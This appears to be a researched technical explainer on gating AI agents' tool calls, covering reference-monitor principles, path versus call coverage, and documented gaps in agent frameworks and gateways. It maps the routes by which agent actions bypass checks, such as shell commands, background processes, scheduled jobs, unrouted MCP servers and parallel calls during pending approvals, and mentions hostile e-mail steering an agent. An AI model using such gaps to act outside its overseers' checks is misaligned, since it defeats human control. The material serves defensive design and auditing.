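# Tool-Call Coverage in AI Agents: Calls That Bypass the Gate and Tools on No Allowlist

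## What a tool call is and what a gate does

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions to reach a goal and ordinary code carries them out. The model produces only text. To look up an order or send an e-mail, it writes a tool call, which is a request, usually a tool name with arguments, that software outside the model executes. The effect of the call is the resulting change or disclosure in the outside world. To limit what an agent can do, developers add a gate, a component that allows, refuses or holds tool calls before they run.

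With any gate, some calls may take effect without reaching it, and tools may appear that its rules do not cover. Security engineers wrote about both problems in the 1970s, when people with different rights had begun to share one computer, and much of their vocabulary still applies.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's customer-support agent that her parcel never arrived and asks for her money back. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange that follows in five steps.

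1. The shop's application sends the model the customer's message together with definitions of the tools it may use. Each definition holds a name such as `refund`, a description of when to use the tool, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types.
2. The model replies with a tool call, made up of a name, the arguments and an identifier.
3. The application runs the call. The code that does this is the dispatcher: it receives the call and runs the matching function, or sends the request to the matching server.
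4. The application returns the result to the model under the same identifier.
5. The model answers the customer or writes further calls, in which case the loop goes round again.

For the third step, OpenAI tells developers "you must execute it", meaning that the application runs the call, not the model. The application doesn't have to run a call it has reason to refuse, so a gate can block the call at this step.

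OpenAI's sample dispatcher selects a function by name. It runs the weather function for `get_weather`, runs the e-mail function for `send_email`, and raises an error for any other name. Unlike a gate, this error check only tests whether a function exists, so the dispatcher would still send a correctly formatted e-mail to the wrong recipient.

The tool registry is the set of tools that the dispatcher can run at a given moment. The list of tools shown to the model usually includes the whole registry, but the two can differ. Developers can restrict the model to a subset of its tools for one request, and OpenAI's tool search feature lets the model load more tool definitions during a task. So a list of tools made when the agent started may be out of date an hour later.

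The text of a call does not always show its full effect. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values the application already has. In its example, a refund function has no parameters, and the application adds the order number. OpenAI also recommends merging functions that always run one after the other, which means one call has two effects. Calls also need not arrive one message at a time. With OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes a program that calls the tools as it runs.

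### Tools on a server: the Model Context Protocol

The shop's developers wrote the refund function themselves, but many agents also use tools that other people maintain. A common way to connect these tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client, a connector inside the agent's application, finds and uses them.

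*Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes two main requests. The client sends `tools/list` to get the names, descriptions and schemas of the server's tools, which are much like the definitions in the first step above. It sends `tools/call` with one tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result or an error. If the server does not know the name, it returns the error "Unknown tool".

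Servers can be local or remote. A local server runs as a subprocess on the same machine as the agent, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output, a transport called stdio. A remote server runs as an independent process at a single web address. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* transport, the client sends each request to the server as a separate HTTP message.

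Some details of the specification bear directly on what a gate can rely on:

- A server's list of tools may change over time. The server should then notify clients that have subscribed to such notices, and they ask for the list again. Clients may also keep a copy for a while; the specification's sample response sets a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes.
- Tool names are unique only within one server. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and an application that combines them needs its own way to tell them apart, such as a prefix.
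- A server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The protocol does not include a gate. Its specification requires servers to have proper access controls, but mostly makes recommendations for the agent's side. There "should" always be a human who can deny a tool call, and clients "should" ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. An application can ignore both recommendations and still implement the protocol correctly.

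### Where a gate can sit

A check can be placed at several points between the model's first word and the final effect, and its position determines what it can inspect.

The check closest to the model is a text filter, which screens the prompt before the model receives it and the response before anyone else does. The cloud provider AWS sells one called Bedrock Guardrails, and AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* starts from the filter's limits. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, and the agent runs the tool without any validation in between: "Tool parameters pass through unchecked." AWS is describing its own product, and it offers further checks to supplement the filter, which is still meant to keep harmful content out of the model's input.

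Even a filter that read every argument would fall short of a gate on actions. It looks for things like personal data, abuse or forbidden topics, and a refund of 400 pounds to the wrong customer contains none of them. It also cannot read an order number that the application adds afterwards. A filter on the agent's final answer runs after the money has left. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also lets developers run a check on the customer's message in parallel with the agent to save time, but the agent may then call the refund tool before the check finishes.

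A gate at the dispatcher avoids the timing problem because the dispatcher has the call in its final form but has not yet run it. In AWS's design, a hook (code that the agent software runs automatically at a fixed point) fires just before each tool call and can cancel it. However, AWS's sample code passes on only text arguments for checking, so a refund amount stored as a number would go unchecked even though the hook fired.

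Developers can instead put the check inside the tool's wrapper, the layer of code around one function. OpenAI gives the example of an order-cancelling tool with a setting that requires approval. When the model calls the tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the function, and the application resumes the same run once a person or a policy has approved or rejected the call. For workflows with several agents, OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The check then applies wherever that tool is used, but every other tool needs its own.

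For tools on a remote server, a network proxy can act as the gate. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 made this easier by putting the tool's name in a header of each HTTP request, so a gateway can authorise the call without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The body remains the source of truth, and the transport has to define how it rejects a request whose header and body don't match. A proxy that reads only headers can identify a call to `refund`, but it can check the amount only if the server's developers have chosen to copy that argument into a header. A local server on stdio doesn't use HTTP to communicate with the client, so a network proxy can't intercept calls between them.

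The operating system is the last place where a call can be stopped before it takes effect. It can deny the agent's process access to a file or a network connection, regardless of which tool the agent used. But its rules apply to files, processes and connections, not to actions such as refunds. If order lookups and refunds go to the same address, a network rule must allow both or block both. OpenAI recommends such boundaries in addition to checks on tool calls when agents do security work. It also wants these systems to fail closed, meaning they refuse the call when the reviewer times out or is unavailable.

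### The reference monitor

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), a preprint on agent security, places the critical boundary at tool execution rather than text generation, and treats every tool call as an access decision. It calls its enforcement layer an "Agentic Reference Monitor", using the term "reference monitor", which is more than fifty years old.

The idea of a gate goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. Anderson and his panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with a legitimate account, whom a login check would not stop. An agent presents a similar problem because it holds valid credentials and a hostile e-mail or web page may steer it.

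A reference monitor checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. Anderson pictured the list as a table with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "execute" in the cells. It made no difference to him whether the columns stood for files or for programs, so a column for each tool is no stretch of the idea. He set three requirements for the mechanism:

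- Nobody can tamper with it. A check that its subjects can alter is worthless.
- Every access invokes it. If the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and the other two requirements then apply to them.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they have no way to know that it works in all cases, or that nothing goes round it.

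Anderson showed how a real system failed. On the HIS 635, a computer of the time, a hardware register acted as a kind of reference monitor by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not apply to every access. If GCOS III itself was counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Anderson thought the success of several penetration exercises was enough to show that the system did not resist tampering.

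An agent's tools can have the same relationship to its gate. Suppose the gate approves a call to a tool, which then contacts other services with its own credentials and no further check. By Anderson's second requirement, the tool's code is now part of the security mechanism. Someone has to protect it and examine it as carefully as the gate, though tool authors rarely write their code with that role in mind.

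### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which correspond to the two difficulties of a gate.

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every protected object. Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also depends on a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because authority can change and someone then has to update the stored result. A user's approval of a tool "for the rest of the session" is one such stored result.

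The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so a system denies access unless a list grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for it is based on how people discover mistakes. If someone leaves an entry off a list of permissions, the system refuses a legitimate request, and an annoyed user quickly reports it. When the missing entry is a prohibition, the system allows something it should have refused, and there may be no sign of this in normal use. Some object in a large system will always have been given too little thought, so it matters which of these mistakes the design produces. For agents, the rule is now usually called default-deny, and it means that the gate refuses any call that matches no grant.

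Neither principle can replace the other. Default-deny cannot block a call that never reaches the gate. A gate that receives every call but allows unfamiliar tool names satisfies complete mediation, yet still lets tools run that nobody has granted. Saltzer and Schroeder said their principles serve best as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to review that part of the design and check whether the problem is real.

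### The support agent's tools

The developers of the shop's agent wrote four functions for it, which look up an order, issue a refund, send an e-mail and search the company's documents. They put each function in a wrapper that checks with the gate first. They also switched on web search, a hosted tool that the model provider runs on its servers, outside the shop's code. Some weeks later, a colleague connected a local MCP server with a few more tools. The agent also has a shell, through which it can run any command that its account on the machine permits.

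The developers' agent has a gate, but which of these tools can the agent use without the gate making a decision? And if the colleague's server lists another tool tomorrow, what will the gate do with the first call to it?

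## What coverage means and how it is counted

The support agent's developers want to know how much of what it can do passes through their gate. They can count the routes in the software or the calls the agent has made, and the two counts can give very different answers.

### Path coverage and call coverage

A path is a route through the software by which an agent can bring about an effect. Path coverage is the share of those routes that lead through the gate:

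*path coverage = gated paths ÷ all paths that reach a protected resource*

A protected resource is anything the developers want the gate to guard, such as customer records or the payment service. Call coverage describes what happened over some period:

*call coverage = executed calls with a decision record ÷ all executed calls*

A decision record is the gate's log entry for one call. This fraction excludes calls the gate refused, because they never ran.

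Suppose the shop's gate checks calls only to the four functions its developers wrapped. The agent also has the hosted web search, the shell and three tools on the colleague's MCP server. That makes nine paths, four of them gated, so path coverage is 44%. If 970 of the 1,000 calls the agent executed last week went to the wrapped functions, call coverage is 97%.

The 97% call coverage comes from a week of ordinary questions about parcels. If a hostile e-mail led the agent to use the shell all afternoon, call coverage would drop, but path coverage would stay at 44% because the shell was already available. However, path coverage counts web search and the shell equally, even though the agent can do far more damage with the shell.

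Several paths can also lead to the same effect. The support agent can send an e-mail through the wrapped function or by running a mail program from the shell. *Metis* (2026), which describes a design for a gate in the software that runs an agent, argues that a gate has to report which paths to an effect it mediates, because equivalent effects can pass through tools with different checks. *Metis* claims "architectural coverage with explicit residuals" for its own design, meaning that it states what the gate leaves out as well as what it covers.

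A single call can also hide further actions. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing a command to commit code to a project, and later runs the script. A gate on tool calls has a decision record for running the script but none for the commit. An agent's call coverage can therefore be 100% while some of its effects happen without a decision.

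### Why the gate cannot supply the denominator

The numerator of each fraction comes from the gate, and the denominator has to come from another source. The gate's configuration lists the tools it guards, and its log records the calls it decided on.

A gate writes a decision record only when a call reaches it, so a call that bypasses it leaves no entry in its log. If the shop's developers divide the number of decisions by the number of calls in that log, they will get 100% however many calls bypassed the gate. To measure coverage, they need to match the log against a second record from the place where calls take effect, such as the payment service, the mail server or the operating system.

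Logs cannot supply the denominator of path coverage, because they have no entries for routes the agent has never used. Someone has to list the routes by reading the code and checking what the agent's account can do on the machine. The tool registry is a good start, but a single tool in it, such as a shell, may open dozens of routes. Developers also cannot assume that a framework's built-in guardrails apply to every kind of tool it offers.

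Deciding what to include in the inventory also takes judgement. Most people would leave out a request for the list of available tools, because it probably doesn't reach anything that needs guarding. But leaving out an ungated path raises the score, so the owner of a gate has an incentive to exclude more paths.

### Coverage and accuracy

Accuracy is how often the gate decides correctly on the calls it receives. Both accuracy and coverage affect how much harm the gate stops:

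*share of harmful calls stopped = share that reach the gate × share of those that the gate refuses*

If a gate blocks every harmful call it receives but receives only 60% of them, it stops 60% of harmful calls. An attacker who knows about an ungated path will use it, so coverage of harmful calls may be well below coverage of calls in general.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports very good accuracy for a firewall that checks tool calls. To install it, a developer adds two lines of code, which patch the library the agent uses to communicate with the model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the patched library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server. The server extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and applies the developer's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for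 a person to review.

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks built from published techniques, including 11 that hid commands in database queries and 8 in shell commands. AEGIS blocked all 48. On 500 harmless calls it raised six false alarms (1.2%), all on legitimate database queries with an "or" condition. The researchers caution that fixed patterns may miss new kinds of attack.

These results don't measure coverage, because the test sent each attack to the firewall. The threat model, which is the list of attacks the system is meant to withstand, excludes any call that bypasses the patched library, such as a direct request to a tool from other code. AEGIS's subtitle, "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", is true only of calls made through the library. The shop could install AEGIS, reproduce the 48 out of 48 result, and still have a script on the same machine that issues refunds without a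 check.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows the reverse, a gate that receives every test call but gets some of them wrong. The gate runs inside the kernel of an experimental operating system, the core part that controls access to the machine's memory, files and network. One layer of the gate uses a language model to judge whether a call is dangerous. Son wrote and labelled 101 test calls, and the gate caught 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly stopped 9 of the 64 harmless ones. With the language-model layer switched off, it caught only 10 of the dangerous ones. Coverage was the same in both runs because every test call went through the gate.

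### One system, four scores

Son was also unusually open about a coverage claim that failed on recounting. In the first version, dated April 2026, Son reported that a test program had listed 123 paths from agents to the system and confirmed that each passed through the gate. In the July revision, Son withdrew the claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated". Son ran a rebuilt test program on 5 July and found 59 paths.

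These paths enter the system through host functions, MCP tools and system calls. Agents run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where they can use only the host functions that the operating system offers them. They can reach MCP tools through these functions. The operating system also has system calls, which are the requests that ordinary programs make to a kernel.

| Way in | Gated | No verdict needed | Ungated | Total |
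|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host functions | 15 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| System calls | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| All | 43 | 10 | 6 | 59 |

Ten paths need no verdict because they only read descriptive information or don't reach a governed resource. The six ungated paths, which Son plans to gate at a later milestone, do reach resources. They include system calls that read and write stored values and send and receive messages.

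The same recount supports at least four scores:

- 73%, if every path counts (43 of 59).
- 88%, if the ten that need no verdict drop out (43 of 49). This follows the definition of path coverage given above.
- 57%, for system calls alone, with the same exclusion (8 of 14).
- 100%, for host functions and MCP tools alone (35 of 35).

Son now claims complete mediation only for host functions and MCP tools. This is arguably justified, because the threat model puts agents in a sandbox where they cannot make system calls. Yet Son's test program lists the system calls among the paths an agent can reach. The 57% is the relevant figure for anyone who lets an agent run as an ordinary program on this operating system.

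The score also depends on what counts as one path. A sandboxed agent calls all 20 MCP tools through a single host function. If that function were counted as one path instead of counting each tool, 24 of 30 paths would be gated, or 80%, with no change to the software. In the recount, Son seems to have put this function among the three that need no verdict, perhaps to avoid counting the tools twice, although Son describes the design as having the function call the gate directly.

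The recount comes from one person testing their own system during a single boot. For the MCP tools, the test program requested the gate's decision without running the tools. The recount listed only synchronous paths, in which the caller waits for an answer, and excluded flaws in the kernel or the sandbox. Even so, readers can recalculate the score from the three published categories, which they could not do from the claim "100% mediated".

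### The fifteen paths in guardscope

Son listed the paths of one operating system. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to list the paths open to agents in general and worked out which of them each common type of control can check. They describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that runs the model's loop and dispatches its tool calls.

The researchers began with the paths that existing harnesses use. Two AI models also proposed lists, and the researchers and models reviewed one another's proposals until they settled on 15 paths. This procedure can't rule out a sixteenth path, so the denominator in guardscope is also an informed judgement.

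The researchers compared eight designs, which differ in where the control sits and in how the rest of the system routes or blocks traffic:

- a bare harness with no control;
- a gateway, meaning a proxy in front of tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP;
- a gateway plus a network rule that blocks direct connections to the outside;
- a gateway and network rule, with the local tool servers routed through the gateway as well;
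- the harness's own permission system;
- the harness's permission system with a gateway in front of the HTTP tool servers;
- a policy engine inside the harness process, which runs when the harness dispatches a tool call;
- a control in the operating system's kernel.

Toyoda and colleagues derived an outcome for each path and design. A path is "checked" if it crosses the point where the control sits, though the control may still allow a call that it should refuse. A path is "blocked" ("prevented" in the paper) if something outside the policy, such as a network rule, stops the action. In the remaining cases, the action bypasses the control or the outcome depends on how the system is configured.

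The table gives their results. It leaves out the bare harness, which checks nothing. The three designs that are inside the harness share one column because their outcomes are the same.

| Path | Gateway | Gateway, direct network blocked | Gateway, direct network blocked, local servers routed | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-process tool: a function runs inside the harness and changes only memory | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
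| Direct-origin operation: a tool inside the harness opens a file or network connection itself | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Subprocess: the harness starts a shell or another program | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Background process: a program keeps running after the call returns | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Direct network connection, other than a tool-server call | bypassed | blocked | blocked | bypassed | checked |
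| Local intermediary: agent code contacts a helper program or database on the same machine | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Tool server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool server over stdio | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool server over another local channel | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Wrapped call: a tool calls a tool server itself | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
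| Delegation to a sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Scheduled job: the harness hands a task to a scheduler or other system service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Output without dispatch: the harness acts on the model's text with no tool call | bypassed | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Other protocol request, such as reading a document from an MCP server | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
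| Reverse request: a tool server sends a request to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Paths checked in every case | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

An ordinary gateway checks only one of the 15 paths in every case. The researchers classified existing products and research systems, mostly from documentation and source code, and gateways were the largest group.

The harness's permission system already checks five paths, and adding a gateway doesn't increase that number. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining these controls adds information for the policy to use but no coverage. Their table gives reason to doubt this. It marks wrapped calls and other protocol requests as "depends" with a gateway alone, but as "bypassed" with a gateway and a permission system together. A gateway that can check a request should still be able to check it when the harness also has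 a permission system.

The kernel design has by far the widest coverage, but its rules, like those of any operating-system control, apply to files, processes and connections, not to actions such as refunds. Unlike a harness's permission system, it also cannot link an operation to a particular tool or session, and its records include programs unrelated to the agent.

Zheng and colleagues, who built the kernel control ActPlane, extracted 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. About 45% of the rules concerned events that a kernel control can match, such as running a command or opening a file, sometimes in a certain order. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, which ActPlane does not do, and the remaining 17% concerned things like how the agent should explain itself. A kernel control might well match a smaller share of the rules for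 other kinds of agents, such as a shop's rules about refunds and discounts.

### How guardscope measured real controls

The table is a set of predictions, and Toyoda and colleagues built a two-stage framework to test them. In the static stage, they examine a control's source code and give a verdict for each of the 15 paths, citing the files that support it. In the empirical stage, they run a fixed list of 15 actions on a real installation and observe what the control does. These actions cover only four of the 15 paths: tool servers over HTTP, tool servers over stdio, direct-origin operations and direct network connections.

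The denominator comes from Tracee, a sensor that records events in the Linux kernel and that the control under test cannot select or change. The framework treats the control's decision records as claims and compares them with Tracee's record. One run goes as follows:

1. The framework starts the harness and the control, then sends one action that the policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Otherwise a control that was still starting up would look like one that the agent had bypassed.
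2. The framework replays the 15 actions through the harness. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
3. Tool calls carry an identifier, which the control copies into its decision record. For actions that produce no decision record, the framework identifies the kernel event by its target, such as a particular file or address.
4. The framework labels each action as checked, bypassed, prevented or indeterminate. If the control claims to have refused an action, the framework also confirms that the action left no trace in the kernel.

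All eight designs ran on the Pi harness, and the plain gateway design also ran on a second harness, OpenClaw. The gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and a separate product, agentgateway, was a second example. Pi supplied its own permission system and policy engine. The kernel control, ActPlane, loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions tried.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened direct network connections or read credentials. The plain gateway recorded decisions only for the tool calls over HTTP. With the network rule in place, the two direct network actions failed, and Tracee confirmed the failures. When local servers were routed through the gateway, it also recorded decisions for the tool calls over stdio.

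The designs inside the harness checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions, which is 7 of 15, or 47%. ActPlane also checked 7 of 15, all of them among the other eight actions. It allowed six and killed one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it does not monitor. A permission system and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run that combination.

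The gateway design produced the same counts in both harnesses, and each design that the researchers ran on two types of processor produced the same counts on both. This suggests that the measurement is repeatable. But the 47% is not an estimate of call coverage for a working agent, because the researchers chose the 15 actions and a real agent might make only tool calls for weeks.

### Do five paths bypass everything outside the kernel?

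The main finding of guardscope is that five paths bypass every design except the one in the kernel: direct-origin operations, background processes, local intermediaries, scheduled jobs and reverse requests. The table supports this count, but guardscope tested only direct-origin operations. It acknowledges that the other four come from reasoning about the designs.

The kernel's advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table. A kernel control catches a scheduled job only if the job later triggers an event that the control monitors, so the kernel design checks only four of the five in every case. The kernel column also shows the most that any control in that position could check. It lists tool calls over HTTP and stdio as checked, but ActPlane missed all of them. Toyoda and colleagues write that their runs confirmed the predictions under every design. For the kernel, this is true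 only if the column is an upper limit. Zheng and colleagues claim only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook, which is a point in the kernel where a control can attach.

Whether an operation counts as direct-origin depends on the definition. When the support agent issues a refund, the gate decides on the call, and then the refund function opens a connection to the payment service. By guardscope's definition, that connection is a direct-origin operation, and it bypasses every check inside the harness, so counting operations gives a lower score here than counting calls. Nothing checks whether the function does what its name suggests, but that is a narrower gap than having no decision on the refund at all.

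The same ambiguity affects the test of process starts. The table lists subprocesses as checked inside the harness, yet the harness controls missed every process start in the runs. The two results are compatible only if the test's processes came from code inside the harness rather than from a dispatched tool call. The researchers' list of four tested paths implies this, but it also means they did not test an ordinary shell call.

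The reasoning about reverse requests seems too strict. Toyoda and colleagues accept that a gateway can check other protocol requests if it handles the protocol itself rather than just passing messages along. Such a gateway should also be able to inspect a request that a tool server sends the other way on the same connection, so "depends" would be a fairer label than "bypassed".

The finding is most convincing for background processes and scheduled jobs, even without a test, because a check made at dispatch ends before the later actions begin. Suppose the shop's developers put the shell behind their gate, and the gate approves a command that schedules a job for 3 a.m. The call has a decision record and counts towards call coverage. When the job runs, it makes no tool call, so the gate makes no further decision.

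## Calls that agent frameworks leave outside their own guardrails

Most agent frameworks include guardrails, but these often check only one kind of tool, which a developer who turns them on may not realize. A framework runs different kinds of tools through different code. One routine calls the functions that developers write, another starts shell commands, and a third passes the conversation to a second agent. Calls to a hosted tool use none of these routines.

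A guardrail usually attaches to one type of tool object or to one of the routines that run tools. Calls to tools of another type, or to tools that run some other way, bypass it. The developer can't tell from a tool's name or description whether the guardrail covers it and has to check the framework's documentation.

### The OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents in Python or JavaScript. Developers can attach checks, called tool guardrails, to individual tools. An input guardrail runs before the tool and can reject the call, and an output guardrail runs afterwards and can replace the result.

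OpenAI limits these checks to function tools in its Python guide, *Guardrails*. Developers make function tools by wrapping their own code in the SDK's `function_tool`. The JavaScript guide, also titled *Guardrails*, had a similar rule in March 2026. According to Arcjet, a company that sells its own gate for agents, OpenAI had extended the JavaScript version by August to tools from local MCP servers that have guardrails configured.

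| Kind of call | Tool guardrail in Python | Tool guardrail in JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Function tool | runs | runs |
| Tool from a local MCP server | not among the covered tools | runs if configured for the server |
| Hosted tool, such as web search or a hosted MCP server | does not run | does not run |
| Built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands or edit files | does not run | does not run |
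| Handoff, which passes the conversation to another agent | does not run | does not run |
| Another agent used as a tool | no direct way to attach one | not mentioned |

If the shop's developers built their support agent with this SDK and attached a guardrail to each of their four functions, path coverage would still be 4 of 9. If they worked in JavaScript and also configured guardrails for the colleague's MCP server, path coverage would rise to 7 of 9, leaving web search and the shell uncovered.

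OpenAI's tool guardrails also don't run when the model sends a program to the code interpreter, because that is a hosted tool, or when the agent runs a script through the built-in shell. OpenAI's guardrail guides don't mention Programmatic Tool Calling, in which a program written by the model calls the developer's own functions, so developers who use it should test whether the guardrails on those functions still run.

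The SDK also has guardrails that attach to a whole agent, but in a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the last. Suppose the shop adds a refund specialist with an input guardrail that rejects requests from customers who haven't logged in. If the support agent hands the conversation to the specialist, that guardrail never runs, because the specialist is second in the chain. A tool guardrail on the refund function would still run, because it belongs to the function and not to the agent.

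Human approvals in the same SDK cover more types of calls than tool guardrails do. OpenAI recommends them for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions, and they work after a handoff or inside an agent used as a tool. The shop could require approval for its shell calls, which can't have a tool guardrail. That would bring path coverage to 8 of 9, leaving only web search uncovered. Web search runs on OpenAI's servers, so the shop's main choice is whether to enable it.

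Buying a gate from another company doesn't necessarily close these gaps. Arcjet's JavaScript product wraps the method that runs a function tool, and its Python product adds an entry to the SDK's own list of tool guardrails. Because both attach to function tools, they have much the same limits. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* lists hosted tools, MCP, agents used as tools, and the computer and shell tools among the tools that neither product covers. Arcjet's coverage is therefore narrower than that of the SDK's own JavaScript guardrails, which can now cover local MCP tools.

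### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is a cloud service for building and running agents. A guardrail in Foundry is a set of controls, each of which specifies a risk, the points at which to scan for it, and what to do if it is found. Two of the four available scan points are the tool call, before it runs, and the tool's response, before it goes any further. Most of the controls scan for harmful content or injected instructions, so they have the same limits as other text filters.

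According to Microsoft, these controls on tools are still in preview, and several conditions have to hold before one scans a call:

- The developer built the agent in the Foundry Agent Service. The guardrails do not apply to other agents that an organisation has registered in Foundry's control plane.
- The agent's guardrail includes a control for tool calls. Once an agent has its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the one on its model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail scans the user's message and the final answer for violence but has no control for tool calls, so nothing scans them.
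- Foundry supports the control for agents. Two preview controls, Spotlighting and Groundedness, have no effect on an agent even when its guardrail contains them.
- The tool itself supports scanning. In April 2026 Microsoft listed eight tools that did, among them Azure Functions, SharePoint, two Bing search tools and tools defined through OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services. For any other tool, controls on the call and the response "won't take effect".

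The last condition is the easiest to miss, because a developer can set a control for tool calls and see it in the configuration while some of the agent's tools run without it. Foundry fails open here, allowing calls that it cannot scan. If it refused them, many agents would stop working as soon as somebody added a control.

Microsoft also offers a gateway for MCP traffic, which applies authentication, rate limits and restrictions on network addresses. It has exclusions of its own, which Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* sets out. Together the two controls leave some tools with neither:

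| Tool in Foundry | Content controls on tool calls (April 2026 list) | AI gateway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAPI or SharePoint tool | supported | not supported |
| MCP tool created in the portal after the gateway was connected | not listed | routed, unless it uses managed OAuth |
| MCP tool created before the gateway was connected | not listed | not routed until someone re-creates it |
| MCP tool defined in code, or one that uses managed OAuth (a way of signing in) | not listed | not supported |

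Foundry sets a tool's route only when someone creates the tool, so an older connection to an MCP server can go straight to the server while a newer connection to the same server goes through the gateway. Microsoft tells developers to check each tool's configuration to confirm that the address belongs to the gateway.

### Checks attached to events, servers and models

A framework can avoid some of these gaps by attaching the check to the tool-call event instead of to each tool. The check should then also run on calls to tools added later, without anyone having to remember to wrap them. The hook in the earlier AWS example works this way. In Strands Agents, which that example uses, a handler that runs before a tool call can also send advice back to the model or ask a person to confirm the call.

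The handler's rules can still miss the new tool. One sample handler requires a subject line on every call to `send_email` and lets calls to all other tools proceed. A call to an e-mail tool with a different name would reach this handler and proceed even without a subject line.

In Microsoft Agent Framework, a code library separate from Foundry, developers set approvals tool by tool. Chaganti shows in *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* that connections to MCP servers have their own setting, which can require approval for all of a server's tools, none of them, or selected ones. A developer who has put approvals on every function still has to choose this setting for each server.

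Checks can also attach to the model. AWS lets customers make Bedrock Guardrails mandatory for every model call in an account. This covers all model calls but adds no coverage of tool calls, so an organisation that reports "guardrails enforced on 100% of calls" may mean only model calls.

### Actions that run while an approval is pending

In all these cases, the call never reaches a gate. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measures a different failure, in which the gate holds its own call but not the calls made alongside it.

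Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds but not for e-mails. A customer asks for her money back, and the model makes two tool calls in one turn, one to issue the refund and one to send an e-mail saying the money is on its way. The framework starts both calls, but it holds the refund for the manager's approval while the e-mail goes out immediately. By the time the manager rejects the refund, the customer has already read that she will get it.

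The approval pauses only one branch of the work, but the manager probably believes that all the work has paused. No wrapper is missing, and if the gate has a rule that allows e-mails, both calls have decision records and coverage is 100%.

Khan argues that the frameworks' documentation encourages this belief. OpenAI, for example, writes that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it", which most people would take to mean the whole run. Khan calls this an implied contract and leaves open whether the behaviour is a bug or a deliberate choice. Khan found no documentation warning that parallel actions continue during an approval.

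To test the frameworks, Khan wrote the smallest possible workflow for each failure. The steps were plain functions with no language model, so every run was the same. Each action with an outside effect added a line to a log at the moment it would have become irrevocable. Khan defined what would count as a violation before running the test. For approvals, a violation occurred if an action beside the gate took effect while the run was waiting for a decision.

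The tests covered recent releases of six frameworks. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the six represent five separate designs.

| What happened | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI | LangGraph.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parallel action ran while approval was pending | yes | yes | yes | yes | no gate to test | yes |
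| An earlier action ran again when the run resumed | yes | no | no | no | not tested or not applicable | yes |
| An action took effect after the caller saw the run cancelled | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The parallel action ran in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. CrewAI has no such gate, because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has finished. The cancellation results depended on how the tool ran. In the five Python frameworks, the late actions came from tools on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt.

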